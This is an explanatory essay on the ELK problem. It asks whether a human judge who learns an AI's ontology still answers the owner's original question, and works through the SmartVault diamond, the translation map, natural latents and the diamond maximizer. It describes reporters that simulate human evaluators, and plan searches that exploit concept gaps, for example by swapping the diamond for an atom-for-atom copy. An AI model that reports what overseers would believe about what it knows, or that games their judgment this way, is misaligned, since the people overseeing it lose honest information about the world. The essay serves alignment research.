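# Whether a human who masters an AI's ontology still answers the original question

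## How learning a machine's concepts could change the question

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training an AI system to report what it knows about the world, including facts its questioners cannot observe. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) set out the problem for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which does theoretical research on AI safety. When ARC published the report, it described the core difficulty as learning how to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. The AI and the human may have different ontologies, the sets of kinds, objects and properties in which each represents the world. An AI's ontology may not contain chairs or diamonds, for example, though a person's does.

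Any mapping between an AI's concepts and human concepts needs a standard of correctness. One candidate is the answer a human would give after fully learning the AI's ontology. This standard is attractive because the human would have the AI's knowledge and still be a person. But learning can change concepts as well as add facts. If the human's concept of a diamond, or of harm, changes during the learning, the human may answer a different question, even though its wording is the same.

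### The predictor and the reporter

Christiano and colleagues explain ELK with an imaginary building, the SmartVault, in which an AI operates sensors and machinery to protect a diamond. The AI uses a predictor, a model that forecasts what the camera will show next, given the footage so far and a proposed series of actions. A search procedure then picks actions whose forecast footage looks good to human raters. Many of these plans are too complicated for a person to follow, so the raters can judge them only by the footage. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), an essay for general readers, gives the example of a thief who tapes a photograph of the diamond over the lens, so that the footage still looks reassuring while the diamond is taken out of the building.

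If a predictor forecasts this footage correctly because it accounts for the photograph, then in some sense it knows about the photograph. Christiano and colleagues don't formally define "know", but roughly, it means that some feature of the predictor's computation tracks the fact and improves its forecasts. To extract such facts, they propose a reporter, a second output that developers attach to the predictor's internal computation to answer questions in ordinary language. Developers would train the reporter on scenes simple enough for people to be sure what happened, and hope that it answers equally well on scenes where people are not sure.

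In an example of what can go wrong, adapted from the same report, a woman gets up from a chair at 7:05 and asks at 7:06 whether the chair beside her is the one she was sitting on. The predictor represents the room as physical fields that change from moment to moment. Its ontology has no lasting objects like her chair, which makes this an ontology mismatch. To answer her, the reporter needs a translation map, a function *c* from states of the world in the AI's ontology to states in hers. The map might treat a pattern in the fields as one chair if the pattern holds together and accounts for its own later shape.

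Suppose someone secretly swapped the chair for an identical one. A reporter that Christiano and colleagues call a direct translator applies *c* to what the predictor has worked out, and answers "no". A human simulator works out what a person watching the forecast footage would conclude, and answers "yes". Without the swap, both answer "yes".

Let A(*q*, *s*) be the answer to question *q* under the woman's concepts when the world is in state *s*. Let *s*′ be the state the predictor infers, in its own ontology, and *h*(*v*) the state she would infer from the video *v*. The direct translator answers A(*q*, *c*(*s*′)), and the human simulator answers A(*q*, *h*(*v*)).

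The two reporters give the same answers on the training data, because it contains only scenes where people can tell what happened. If people mislabel some of those scenes, the human simulator fits the data better, since it copies their mistakes. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved a general version of this in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. Even if an evaluator gives perfect feedback throughout training, a training method that does not favor one equally capable system over another may produce one that simulates the evaluator, provided the evaluator is wrong in at least one circumstance outside training.

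Their proof sets ontology mismatch aside by assuming that the AI and the developers share one set of variables, so an honest answer is the value that is most probable under the AI's own model. Friedl and colleagues acknowledge that without this assumption it is hard even to define the problem. They ask what it would mean to answer honestly about a variable that "does not map to anything in your world model". For the woman's chair, the shared-variable definition gives no answer until somebody supplies *c*.

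### Why appeal to an informed judge

Nobody has an independent definition of *c*. Christiano and colleagues say they cannot specify precisely what the translation functions should do, or even why one should expect them to exist. Their intuition is that the AI's model and the human's each correspond to reality, since both predict well, and that a correct translation composes these two correspondences. This is a reasonable picture of *c*, but it gives no procedure for checking a proposed *c*. Present-day humans cannot check one by looking at its answers, because the hard scenes are the ones they would label wrongly.

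A natural response is to improve the humans. Christiano and colleagues first consider having one person operate the vault, try to fool the other observers and then label the scenes herself. She knows where she tampered, but she plans in ordinary human concepts, and an AI could exploit some fact about transistors that no human understands. They next consider AI assistants that teach people new science. They question how much computation this would take, because gradient descent, the automatic adjustment of a model's parameters to fit data, may reach some knowledge with far less computation than it takes to make that knowledge teachable. They then consider using machine learning to search for the changes to the humans' own model of the world that would let them predict the footage best, which the humans would then adopt. Taken to its limit, this approach produces the informed judge, who cannot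 be fooled because she understands everything the AI represents.

Recent work still uses similar figures. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes training a language model with oversight that ranges from weak to strong, to draw out at deployment what the model has learned about an "ideal" evaluator.

The 2021 report also contains a sentence that can be read as requiring an informed judge. Christiano and colleagues limit themselves to what they call narrow elicitation, which means they want answers only to questions that already mean something to the human, and only in cases whose correct answer is "unambiguous to someone who understood what was happening". Read strictly, this requires less than an informed judge, since the woman can understand that a stranger swapped her chair without learning any field theory. Christiano and colleagues make the same point about their vault, where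 a person who could never follow the robbery can still understand that the diamond is not in the room. The stronger reading becomes tempting when the only full account of what happened is in the AI's terms, because then "someone who understood" has to be someone who learned those terms.

### The objection

The case against the informed judge runs as follows.

1. To serve as the standard, the judge must master the AI's ontology, because the facts that settle a hard case may have no adequate statement in her old terms.
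2. Mastering a new ontology can change what a word such as "diamond" means to her.
3. When she then hears the question, she answers it with the concept she has now.
4. So the answer that she endorses may belong to a successor question, one in the same words but with a concept that has replaced the original. Her endorsement does not show that the answer is right for the original question, as the person who asked it meant it before any of this learning.

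Let J(*q*, *s*′) be the verdict the judge reaches directly in the AI's ontology. The standard works if J(*q*, *s*′) equals A(*q*, *c*(*s*′)) in the cases that matter, but the judge's training doesn't guarantee this. Defining *c* as whichever map makes the two sides equal would make the equation trivially true, and any change in the judge's concepts would then be built into the translation, where nobody could detect it.

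An AI's answer translated into human concepts may differ from the answer of a person who has learned the AI's concepts. Christiano and colleagues discuss a case that illustrates this, although they use it for another purpose. In it, overseers believe that miasma, a kind of bad air, causes influenza, while their AI represents viruses. If ten people catch influenza after a party, they suggest, the reporter should say that miasma was present, because something real produces the pattern that people use the word to describe. If a poisoner made the guests ill instead, it should say that miasma was absent. A person who had learned virology would probably reject the question in both cases and say that there is no such thing as miasma. Christiano and colleagues would not count a failure on this question against a proposed method, because the concept of miasma is too thin to support unambiguous statements.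 That seems fair for miasma, but it is disputed whether the concepts of "diamond" and "harm" are robust enough to support such statements.

The second premise has some independent support. *Learning Extensible Human Concepts Requires Human Values* argues that people revise their ontology when they meet sufficiently novel situations, and that their values steer the revision. If this is right, we could not predict how someone will extend her concepts from her present ones alone, even if we knew those perfectly. Two judges with different values could then learn the same physics but form different concepts of a diamond, and the standard would give no single answer. P. F. Strawson raised a similar worry when he complained that Rudolf Carnap changed the subject by replacing vague concepts with exact ones.

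The first three premises can each be challenged. The first is doubtful because many hard cases may depend on facts that the judge's old terms can describe, as the swapped chair does. The second is doubtful because most learning leaves concepts unchanged. The third assumes that the judge has only one concept to answer with. But people can often say how a word was used in their grandparents' time, and a judge might likewise follow the instruction to answer the question as she would have meant it before her training. That instruction helps only if she can still apply the old standard, and whether she can is a question about human psychology.

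Another reply is to accept the conclusion but deny that it matters. Christiano and colleagues argue that an AI may not need to answer borderline questions, since by the time it is unclear whether people are alive, healthy and happy, something has already gone wrong. Similarly, a commenter in the discussion of *implications of automated ontology identification* argues that in a great many situations it seems entirely clear what it would mean for the diamond to be in the vault, but humans cannot see whether it is. If the judge and the original asker agree in all of those situations, disagreement in borderline cases matters little. The objection is therefore strong only to the extent that new concepts change the verdict in clear cases.

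### Enrichment, refinement and replacement

A change of answer is not evidence of a change of concept. A buyer who learns that her stone is glass stops calling it a diamond, but her concept of a diamond stays the same. We can distinguish three things that learning can do to a concept. A concept's extension is everything it applies to.

**Enrichment** is learning more about the things a concept applies to without changing the standard for applying it. A swimmer who learns that the moon drives the tides knows more about tides but still counts the same risings of the sea as tides.

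**Refinement** splits one concept into several that coincide in ordinary cases but differ in others. For example, egg donation split "mother" into the woman who supplies the egg and the woman who gives birth, who are usually the same person.

**Replacement** means giving up one concept for another that has a different standard for when it applies, whether or not the word stays the same. "Malaria" once meant the bad air of marshes and now means a disease caused by a parasite.

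A rough way to tell enrichment, refinement and replacement apart is to explain the new facts to someone who has only the old concept, in words she understands, and ask her the question again. If she reaches the new answer, the learning was enrichment. If she asks which of two things the questioner means, it was refinement. If she understands the facts and still gives the old answer, the people who now answer differently have replaced her concept. But in a severe ontology mismatch, there may be no way to explain the facts in words she understands, and then enrichment and replacement are very hard to tell apart from outside. The judge who learned the new concepts may not be able to tell either, since a new standard she has absorbed will feel to her like a clearer understanding of what the word always meant.

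Enrichment does not harm the informed-judge standard and is the reason for wanting a judge. Refinement leaves the judge with two answers where the asker expected one, and she can say so if she notices the split. The objection is about replacement.

### Three senses of "same question"

Whether a question survives also depends on what one means by the same question, and the phrase has at least three senses.

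The weakest is *same words*. The judge always meets it, and "malaria" shows how little it secures.

A question keeps the *same subject matter* if its key terms still refer to the same things, or close enough to the same things that the earlier and later speakers could disagree about one of them. The woman who asks about her chair and the physicist who answers her are talking about the same object, however differently they would describe it.

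The question keeps the *same purpose* if the new answer still serves the end for which someone asked. *Implications of automated ontology identification* gives the example of a surgical robot with a plan that would turn a pet dog into its own mirror image, down to the molecules. Every organ would work, but the dog would starve because its body could no longer use any food on Earth. A biologist might defensibly answer "yes" to the question "is the dog healthy?" That answer would be about the right dog and in the right words, but it would not serve the owner's purpose, because the dog would die within days. Nobody would mind if the diamond in the vault were mirrored in the same way, because the owner wants different things from a diamond and a dog.

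A question's purpose can also remain after one of its concepts is replaced. Someone who asks whether there is miasma in a sickroom wants to know whether she will fall ill if she goes in. The answer "There is a virus in the air" drops the concept of miasma but still tells her what she needed to know. Someone who judges answers mainly by purpose can therefore accept some that change the subject matter, and will reject some that preserve it but don't serve the purpose.

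### What a case must show

A past change of ontology can test the objection only if someone learned to reason in the new terms, which takes more than hearing the new facts, and there is a record of how people applied the word before and after.

Such a case supports the objection when the later answer differs on something that was clear by the earlier standard and new information about it does not explain the difference. The support is stronger if the people who changed did not notice the change, or could no longer say how they would have answered before, because then no instruction would get the judge to answer the original question.

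A case weakens the objection when people who have mastered the new ontology can still apply the old concept on request, or when their answers changed only on cases that earlier speakers had never needed to decide. A case where they knowingly split the concept weakens the objection only partly, because a judge in their position could tell the asker that her question has become two and let her choose. If people kept the word but changed the standard for applying it, the effect on the objection depends on why they had wanted the answer, since an answer to a successor question that serves the old purpose may be all the asker needs.

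## The diamond in the vault

The SmartVault is a good test of the objection because its question, "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?", is so plain. The diamond's owner knows what she means by it and what would make the answer "no". If mastering the AI's ontology could change what this question means to her, it could probably change the meaning of most other questions too.

### Adopting the best model

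Christiano and colleagues use the term "imitative generalization" for the strategy that would produce an informed judge. They describe it for people and machines that reason with Bayes nets, which are networks of variables, or nodes, with arrows showing which variables depend directly on which others. The owner's net might include one node for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the SmartVault" and "inside a robber's pack", and another for whether a robber is in the building. The predictor's net might instead have a node for every point in space, whose value is whatever occupies that point.

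The strategy runs as follows.

1. Take the space of all the changes that people could make to their own net.
2. Train a function that takes a proposed change and works out how a person with AI assistants would predict the footage after making it.
3. Search for the change that would let people predict best, with a penalty for changes that people consider improbable.
4. Have someone adopt the winning change, operate the vault with her new net and answer questions about the resulting videos. Her answers become labels for training the reporter.

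Let *z* be a change, π(*z*) the probability that people give it, and P_z(*v* | *a*) the probability that someone who has made the change gives to footage *v*, where *a* is the earlier footage and the actions taken. A natural way to write the search is

maximize log π(*z*) + Σᵢ log P_z(*v*ᵢ | *a*ᵢ),

where the sum runs over the recorded scenes.

Gradient descent finds the new net, so people might acquire knowledge that scientists would take longer to discover. Christiano and colleagues consider the idea very speculative, but they assume it works in order to see whether a problem remains. They hope the winning change would add to the human net without altering its familiar parts. For example, it might teach people how transistors behave while "diamond" and "robber" keep their meaning. That would be enrichment, and the judge would answer the original question with better information.

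However, the search rewards only good predictions of footage and plausible changes. In the worst case, the best net has no node for diamonds or robbers. Someone who adopted it could predict the camera's pictures very well, but it is unclear how she could label anything else. Christiano and colleagues call this counterexample ontology mismatch. They mention a hope that people might need gradient descent only for narrow models, such as a model of transistors, and could keep the rest of their worldview. They set this hope aside because they want a method that works even if the most useful AI models are broad and incomprehensible.

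### A node that keeps its name

A footnote to the counterexample adds that the search might formally keep the nodes but change their meaning, which Christiano and colleagues call "just as bad (or worse if the human doesn't notice the changed meaning)". This sums up the objection to the informed judge, though they don't develop it.

The unnoticed change is worse because the judge doesn't know to stop labeling. If the diamond node has vanished, she can tell the developers she has nothing to consult, and the procedure stops. If the node is still there with a new meaning, she consults it and answers with confidence. The developers then train the reporter on her answers, and it learns to answer the successor question. More labels only make it better at this. Friedl and colleagues prove that if an evaluator's mistakes during training follow a learnable pattern, every agent that performs optimally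 will reproduce the evaluator's judgments, mistakes included. By the owner's standard, a judge who consistently applies a changed concept makes mistakes of this kind.

A node's meaning can change quite easily, because the net's forecasts depend on the node's arrows and probabilities, not on its label. Suppose the winning change ties the node "diamond on pedestal" to the present arrangement of carbon atoms and cuts its link to who carried what out of the building. The forecasts of the footage need not get worse, since the camera records only what is in front of it. But a person who reasons with this net will now infer "yes" even if a perfect copy has replaced the diamond. The penalty for improbable changes may not prevent this. People can judge how likely a claim about the world is, but a change in what a node stands for may not look like a claim.

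Christiano and colleagues see some hope for solving the problem. They compare it to aliens who simulate our universe handing us the program, enough computing power to run it, and the software that turns it into video. Discovering the program's rules by science might have taken tens of thousands of years, but watching it run and looking for the parts that correspond to ordinary things might take only a few. Once we found the true correspondence, they suggest, our understanding might "click into place". Developers could then use the correspondence to train a reporter. But Christiano and colleagues want to describe how people would recognize a correct correspondence for any net they might receive, and they say that without such a description they are back at square one.

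The comparison with the aliens' program also assumes that the people studying the program still have their ordinary concepts, which is what the objection denies. They see themselves walking about in the video and search the code for whatever produces them, so their sense that a correspondence fits is evidence about the original concepts. A judge who has replaced her concept of a diamond could have the same sense of fit on finding the code for the new concept. Even for people who have kept their concepts, this sense is better at excluding absurd correspondences than at choosing between two that are nearly alike.

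### Two world-models and a map

Christiano has a notation that makes the possible disagreement exact. A person's world-model is W = (S, P, Ω, O).

- S is the set of histories that she can represent. Each history might specify some rigid objects and how they move.
- P gives the probability of each history.
- Ω is the set of possible observations, such as videos.
- O(*s*) is the video that history *s* would produce.

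The AI's world-model is W′ = (S′, P′, Ω, O′). It shares the observations with the person's model but has its own histories, its own probabilities and its own account of how histories produce videos. The translation map *c* takes each member of S′ to a member of S. The function Answer(*q*, *p*) gives the ordinary-language answer to question *q* for a person whose beliefs are the probability distribution *p* over S. For a video ω, Christiano then defines

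HumanAnswer(*q*, ω) = Answer(*q*, P(*s* | O(*s*) = ω)),

IntendedAnswer(*q*, ω) = Answer(*q*, *c*(P′(*s*′ | O′(*s*′) = ω))).

The human simulator gives HumanAnswer, based on the human histories that would explain the video. The direct translator gives IntendedAnswer, based on the AI's histories and *c*. HumanAnswer doesn't need *c*, which may be extremely complicated, so a training process that favors simple reporters may well produce the human simulator.

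Christiano's notation has no term for the informed judge, so we have to add one, in which J is again her direct verdict:

JudgeAnswer(*q*, ω) = J(*q*, P′(*s*′ | O′(*s*′) = ω)).

For a question with a yes-or-no answer, let Y be the set of AI histories that *c* translates into a "yes", and let Y_J be the set that the judge herself would call "yes". Given the video,

JudgeAnswer − IntendedAnswer = P′(in Y_J but not Y) − P′(in Y but not Y_J),

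where both answers are probabilities of "yes". They are sure to be equal if Y and Y_J are the same set, apart from histories that have no probability. They can also be equal by accident, when the judge's extra "yes" cases happen to be exactly as probable as her extra "no" cases. Agreement on one video is therefore weak evidence that she has kept the owner's concept.

### Four things that could be on the pedestal

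Suppose the footage shows a gleaming stone on the pedestal throughout, and the predictor divides its probability among four histories. The numbers are invented. The owner's concept requires her own stone to be there, while the successor concept requires only something with the right structure.

| What happened | Probability | Owner's concept | Structure-only concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touched the stone | 0.70 | yes | yes |
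| Someone swapped it for a fake | 0.10 | no | no |
| Someone took it apart and reassembled the same atoms | 0.15 | unsettled | yes |
| Someone took it and left an atom-for-atom copy | 0.05 | no | yes |

Under the owner's concept, the probability that the diamond is still on the pedestal is 0.70 if a reassembled stone doesn't count as hers and 0.70 + 0.15 = 0.85 if it does. Under the structure-only concept, it is 0.70 + 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.90. A person with only the footage would be nearly certain of "yes". The judge does better than the human simulator because she allows for the fake, but she still overstates the owner's answer by 0.05 to 0.20.

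Up to 0.15 of this gap comes from the reassembled stone. This part is refinement, because the owner's concept doesn't settle whether that stone is her diamond, and nothing in her life has required it to. If she heard what had happened, she might ask whether the question was about the same atoms or about an object that had existed without interruption. The remaining 0.05 comes from the copy, and it is replacement. If someone told the owner in ordinary words that a thief has her stone and has left a perfect copy, she would understand completely and say that her diamond is gone, while the judge, who knows the same facts, would say that it is on the pedestal.

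A gap of 0.05 can change whether an AI's plan is accepted. If the owner accepts only plans with at least a 0.88 probability of keeping her diamond in place, this plan fails by her own concept, whatever she decides about reassembly, but passes by the judge's. Worse, the search for plans can exploit the difference. A plan that sells the stone and builds a copy would score 1.00 with the judge and 0 with the owner. If the copy costs less to guard, or the proceeds count in the plan's favor, the AI will prefer that plan.

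The example shows only that if learning the AI's physics led a person to use the structure-only concept, this could change her answer in a clear case as well as in borderline ones. She might well not adopt that concept and go on caring where her own stone is.

### Why past answers do not fix the map

Developers cannot identify the right *c* just by requiring it to reproduce people's past answers. In the scenes that people understood, the stones were either genuine and untouched or ordinary fakes. A map that tracks the owner's stone and a map that checks only structure give the same answers in all of these scenes.

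A more general argument shows that true answers do little to constrain a translation. Suppose a reporter has a dictionary that pairs each human word with a pattern in the predictor's computation. We can swap the patterns, so that "diamond" is paired with the predictor's representation of eggs, and change the rest of the dictionary to match. Every sentence that was true under the old dictionary is still true under the new one. Kurt Gödel's completeness theorem implies a stronger result: any consistent set of sentences in first-order logic, a standard formal language, has an interpretation that makes them all true, and logicians know how to construct one.

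A training process that can draw on a large network might do something similar for whatever its teacher said. The resulting reporter's statements would all be true by its own dictionary, but they would only repeat what the teacher already believed. When two people translate for each other, either can object to a bad rendering, but a predictor can't signal that its states have been misread. The reporter therefore needs the intended dictionary as well as honesty, and the teacher's approval doesn't identify which dictionary that is.

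More data and a penalty on complicated dictionaries would probably eliminate the wild ones, such as one that swaps eggs for diamonds, because few things are alike enough to be swapped in every sentence. But they wouldn't eliminate the structure-only map, which fits all the data from before anyone could copy a stone atom by atom. It may even be the simpler map, because it needs only the arrangement of atoms at one moment, while the owner's concept requires the stone's history.

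Christiano and colleagues also consider penalizing reporters that would work with many different predictors. A direct translator depends on the details of one net. It might test whether the 38th node equals the 187th, for example, and would produce gibberish if someone rearranged the nodes. A human simulator uses only the video, so it would still work. But they find that a bad reporter could evade the penalty by memorizing what its predictor looks like and giving nonsensical answers when paired with a different one. The penalty also wouldn't separate the owner's concept from the structure-only concept, since translating either depends on the predictor's details.

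Friedl and colleagues avoid the difficulty by assuming that the developers and the AI share the same variables. They use causal influence diagrams, which show how the variables in an environment affect one another, what an agent can observe when it makes a decision, and what its training rewards. They define a question as a request for the value of one variable. Each variable has a unique name, and the possible questions are those names. Their running example is an AI that answers questions about the weather from reports of temperature, rainfall and wind. The developers never observe whether the sun was shining, but "sunshine" refers to the same variable for them and for the AI.

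In such a diagram, "the owner's stone is on the pedestal" and "a stone with the right structure is on the pedestal" would be separate variables. An agent could report the wrong one, but the question could not change from being about one to being about the other. The impossibility result of Friedl and colleagues therefore applies to people and AIs that already agree on what the question means, and it gives no reason to think that the question keeps its meaning when concepts change. They suggest that later models could give each agent its own subjective picture of the world.

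### Could the judge keep both models?

One reply to the objection is that the judge can keep W while she learns W′ and answer the question in its old sense by applying *c* to the AI's account of what happened. In the four-history example, this judge answers correctly about the copy, because she translates the AI's account as "a thief has taken the diamond" and answers "no".

The reply is less convincing for events that the old model cannot represent. If every history in S consists of whole rigid objects moving about, S has no history in which a stone comes apart into atoms and goes back together. *c* could map that event to a history in which the stone never moved, or to one in which the stone ceased to exist and a new one appeared, and the old model doesn't determine which is right. If the owner chooses, she is extending her concept, and she might reasonably have extended it the other way.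 If the judge chooses, *c* reflects the inclinations of someone whose concepts are in doubt, and the owner can't check the choice when nobody can describe the event in her words.

Perhaps people could certify *c* by its structure, without ruling on each case. Let *t* be a change that anyone can describe, such as turning the camera slightly to the left, and let *f* and *f*′ carry out that change in the human's model and the AI's. A good translation should satisfy

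*c*(*f*′(*t*, *s*′)) = *f*(*t*, *c*(*s*′)),

so that it makes no difference whether we translate before or after the change. Similarly, translating a state and then predicting what follows should give the same result as predicting first and then translating. Such tests could expose a map that translates a hacked camera as a real diamond. A slightly different hack might leave a visible flaw in the picture, and the map's translation would then jump from "diamond" to "hacked camera" although almost nothing had changed in the AI's model.

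But to apply the tests, someone must already know what turning the camera means in the AI's terms, which is part of the translation the tests are supposed to verify. The tests also do little to distinguish the original stone from a perfect copy, since the two differ only in their history before the swap and respond alike to anything done to them afterward.

What *c* leaves out may not matter. If an AI's model includes bacteria and a person's does not, *c* will discard the bacteria, and Alice's cough will look to that person like bad luck. But events that people cannot understand may matter to them only through consequences they can understand, such as Alice being ill. If so, *c* can treat the reassembled stone arbitrarily, since the owner still has a stone made of the same atoms that does everything hers did. The copy is different because the owner understands very well that somebody else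 has her diamond. So a judge who really keeps both models can handle the copy, which is the case that matters most here.

### Asking only narrow questions

Another reply is that narrow elicitation doesn't require an AI to answer questions whose right answer is ambiguous. Christiano and colleagues treat a quick swap of the diamond for a fake as a central case of undetectable robbery, and a slow exchange of its atoms for new carbon atoms, one by one over many years, as a non-central case. They would presumably group the reassembled stone with the slow exchange and set it aside. But the copy is very close to the quick swap, because in both cases a thief leaves with the diamond and only the quality of the replacement differs.

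Excluding ambiguous cases doesn't resolve the disagreement about the copy, because neither party finds the case ambiguous. The owner says "no" and the judge says "yes", both without hesitation. If the test is whether the answer is unambiguous to someone who understands what is happening, both answers pass.

Christiano and colleagues' treatment of examples that do seem ambiguous is more helpful. They ask why an object looks as it does instead of what it is. They return to the chair from their earlier example and suppose that someone replaces it one tiny piece at a time between 7:05 and 7:06. This is a fast version of the ship of Theseus, the old puzzle about a ship whose planks are replaced until no originals are left. People can argue about whether it is still the same chair. But it looks the same because someone chose matching pieces, and it would be plainly wrong to say that it looks the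 same because nothing has happened to it.

Christiano and colleagues treat a strawberry in the same way. Suppose someone asks an AI to create a strawberry on a plate from scratch. Nobody can say exactly which arrangements of atoms count as a strawberry, so they don't expect a clear answer to "Is that really a strawberry?" and instead ask where it came from. An ordinary strawberry came from a plant, which grew from a seed, which came from another plant. If we follow this chain back far enough, we reach a plant that existed before the AI had done anything unusual, and there the word "strawberry" raises no difficulty. If the AI assembled the fruit directly, the chain ends in something the questioner can't explain, and the AI should at least report that.

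Applying this method to the vault means asking whether the stone on the pedestal looks like yesterday's diamond because it is the same stone and nobody has interfered with it. The answer is "yes" only if nobody touched it, which has a probability of 0.70. The owner and the structure-only judge disagree about what counts as the diamond still being there, but the new question doesn't depend on that, so they should agree on this number.

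The new question is stricter than the one the owner asked. A security system that used it would raise an alarm about the reassembled stone, which may be as good to her as the original, and also if a jeweler took the stone away to clean it and brought it back. These extra alarms are probably worth tolerating. But the owner gets an answer to a substitute question, which is useful because it serves much the same purpose as her own.

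The substitute also contains concepts that learning might change. In a world of constantly changing fields, something is always happening to every stone, so a judge who misread "nobody has interfered" could answer "no" about every object in the building. Christiano and colleagues offer some help. In all the cases that worry them, the scene looks normal only because someone worked to make it look normal. A moving picture in front of the camera could have shown anything, and it shows a quiet room only because somebody made sure it did. The difference between a normal appearance that needs no special effort and one that does may be easier to find in an alien ontology than the concept of a diamond.

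Christiano and colleagues also limit how much hidden detail the AI must reveal. Suppose Alice asks Bob for a random number, and he says "7" because tiny machines have influenced his neurons. They would accept "chance" as the explanation, because Alice never had a better one. But if she asks him for the capital of France, and a machine in his brain produces the word "Paris", it is wrong to say he answered from what he learned in school. On this standard, an AI need not teach people its ontology, but it must not confirm an ordinary explanation that is false. This makes the informed judge less necessary, as long as people can ask their important questions in terms of explanations they already have.

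### Variables that survive translation

Neither reply so far settles whether a correct *c* exists. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) asked when one agent can be sure that its concepts are expressible in another agent's ontology. Their two agents, Alice and Bob, each have a probabilistic model of two observable things, X₁ and X₂. Each model explains the observables with hidden variables, or latents (Λᴬ for Alice and Λᴮ for Bob). The result depends on three conditions.

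- **Agreement on observables.** Alice's model and Bob's give the same probabilities to every combination of X₁ and X₂.
- **Mediation.** Each agent's latent accounts for the whole connection between X₁ and X₂. If Alice knew Λᴬ, learning X₁ would tell her nothing more about X₂, and the same holds for Bob and Λᴮ.
- **Redundancy.** X₁ alone is enough to work out Λᴬ, and so is X₂ alone.

A latent that satisfies mediation and redundancy is called a natural latent. Wentworth and Lorell consider two models, Alice's and Bob's, that agree on the observables and whose latents both satisfy mediation. They prove that Alice can guarantee that her latent Λᴬ is a function of Bob's latent Λᴮ, whatever latent he uses, if and only if Λᴬ is natural.

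If Alice can read Λᴬ from either observable alone, then the two observables share that information. Bob's latent Λᴮ explains their whole connection, so everything they share passes through it, and Λᴮ must contain Λᴬ. Conversely, suppose Λᴮ must contain Λᴬ whichever latent Bob chooses. He could choose X₁ or X₂ itself, since each trivially satisfies mediation, so each observable must determine Λᴬ by itself, which is the redundancy condition.

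Temperature is the standard example. In a gas at equilibrium, any reasonably large chunk gives almost the same estimate of the temperature, and once we know the temperature, we can learn almost nothing about one chunk from the details of a distant one. The theorem also allows some error in mediation and redundancy. In a worked example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and then does the same again. After seeing one batch, she has an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the other, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. The theorem implies that someone who knows the coin's bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority.

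In the vault, Alice is the owner and Bob is the AI. If "the diamond is on the pedestal" is a natural latent in her model, it is a function of the AI's latents, however alien they are. A correct *c* therefore exists for that variable, and a judge who has mastered the AI's ontology has what she needs to recover the old concept. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* explains why this would be valuable. What people want depends on latent variables in their own models of the world, such as whether the diamond is there, and an AI can act on what they want only if translation preserves those variables. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that the judge will use the old variable when she hears the old word. Wentworth and Lorell note that agents still have the hard work of finding out which words refer to which latents.

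An exact natural latent exists only if some quantity can be read from either observable alone (redundancy) and accounts for everything the two have in common. If the observables are the two halves of the vault footage, the owner's variable fails this test, because all four histories produce the same pictures and neither half reveals whether her stone is there. Given this footage, her variable still has 0.61 bits of uncertainty if a reassembled stone counts as hers, and 0.88 bits if it doesn't. Redundancy is averaged over all possible footage, so it could still hold approximately if deceptive footage were rare. The theorem would then guarantee a translation that is reliable on average but might be wrong about robberies, which are the reason for wanting a translation.

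The requirement that the two agents agree on observables is also a problem. In the forum discussion of *Natural Latents*, a coauthor acknowledges that the theorems may fail when the agents' predictions agree only approximately, although another version of the theory avoids this to some extent. ELK matters most when the AI predicts much better than people do, and then even approximate agreement is too much to expect. A commenter there adds that people often care about things that typical sensors don't come close to determining. A claimed proof that a looser kind of natural latent always implies one of the strict kind was also withdrawn because of a fatal flaw.

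Wentworth and Lorell have some evidence that the outlook is better in practice than the theorem guarantees. Babies learn new words from a handful of examples, which suggests that people divide up the world in similar ways before they hear the words. Neural networks also seem to contain many concepts that people recognize, and different networks seem to converge on similar ones. Christiano and colleagues think it plausible that AI models mostly use familiar concepts, but they don't want to rely on it. They think it unlikely that an AI would think only in terms of fundamental physics, and they expect that such an AI would be comparatively easy to translate. They worry more about messy models that follow no scheme a person would recognize.

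Even where natural latents exist, they may preserve the wrong concept of a diamond. Suppose the observables are two separate chunks of the stone. Either chunk alone shows whether the stone is crystalline carbon, so "made of diamond" is probably close to a natural latent, much as temperature is for a gas. "The owner's stone" is not, because every chunk of a perfect copy matches the corresponding chunk of the original. With these observables, the theorem gives reason to expect the structure-only concept to survive, but no reason to expect the owner's concept to. Whether the owner still has her diamond might be a natural latent over observables outside the vault, such as the thief's house and a buyer's accounts, if a theft left traces in both and either was enough to reveal it.

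## Diamonds after nuclear physics and laboratory-grown stones

If we set aside the owner's own stone and consider diamond only as a material, it seems to have an exact definition: the amount of diamond in a place is the number of carbon atoms there that are bound to four other carbon atoms. If any everyday concept can keep its meaning in a new ontology, this one should.

### The diamond maximizer

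Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, builds a thought experiment on this definition. In it, the only goal of an agent with unlimited computing power is to turn as much of the universe as it can into diamond. The goal is deliberately simple, so that the main remaining difficulty is how to find diamonds in the agent's model of the world.

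The agent's programmers know about atoms but not what is inside them. They give the agent a world-model that lists every atom, along with a number for its type and the atoms it is bound to. Carbon is type 6. The agent counts the type-6 atoms bound to exactly four other type-6 atoms and picks the actions that maximize this count.

Then the agent sees experimental evidence that atoms have nuclei. A sensible agent would conclude that a carbon atom is a nucleus of six protons with electrons around it, and would count those from then on. Arbital calls this step utility rebinding, and nobody has a formula for it. An agent that can't take this step can consider only worlds built from indivisible atoms, so its best explanation of the new evidence is a giant computer, itself made of indivisible atoms, that simulates nuclear physics and feeds the results to the agent's camera. The agent then tries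 to make diamond in the world outside the simulation and no longer cares about the stones in our world.

The maximizer has the reverse of the informed judge's problem, because it applies the old concept so rigidly that nothing in our world fits it. Leaving a definition unchanged therefore does not preserve a question, since someone still has to work out how "carbon" applies to nuclei.

### What "carbon" should pick out

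The answer "any nucleus with six protons" is less obvious once we count neutrons. Atoms of the same element can have different numbers of neutrons, and these variants are called isotopes. About 98.9% of natural carbon is carbon-12, which has six neutrons, and almost all the rest is carbon-13, which has seven. There are also traces of carbon-14, which has eight. Carbon-14 is radioactive, and half of any sample turns into nitrogen in about 5,700 years. The programmers had never heard of neutrons, so their definition doesn't address isotopes.

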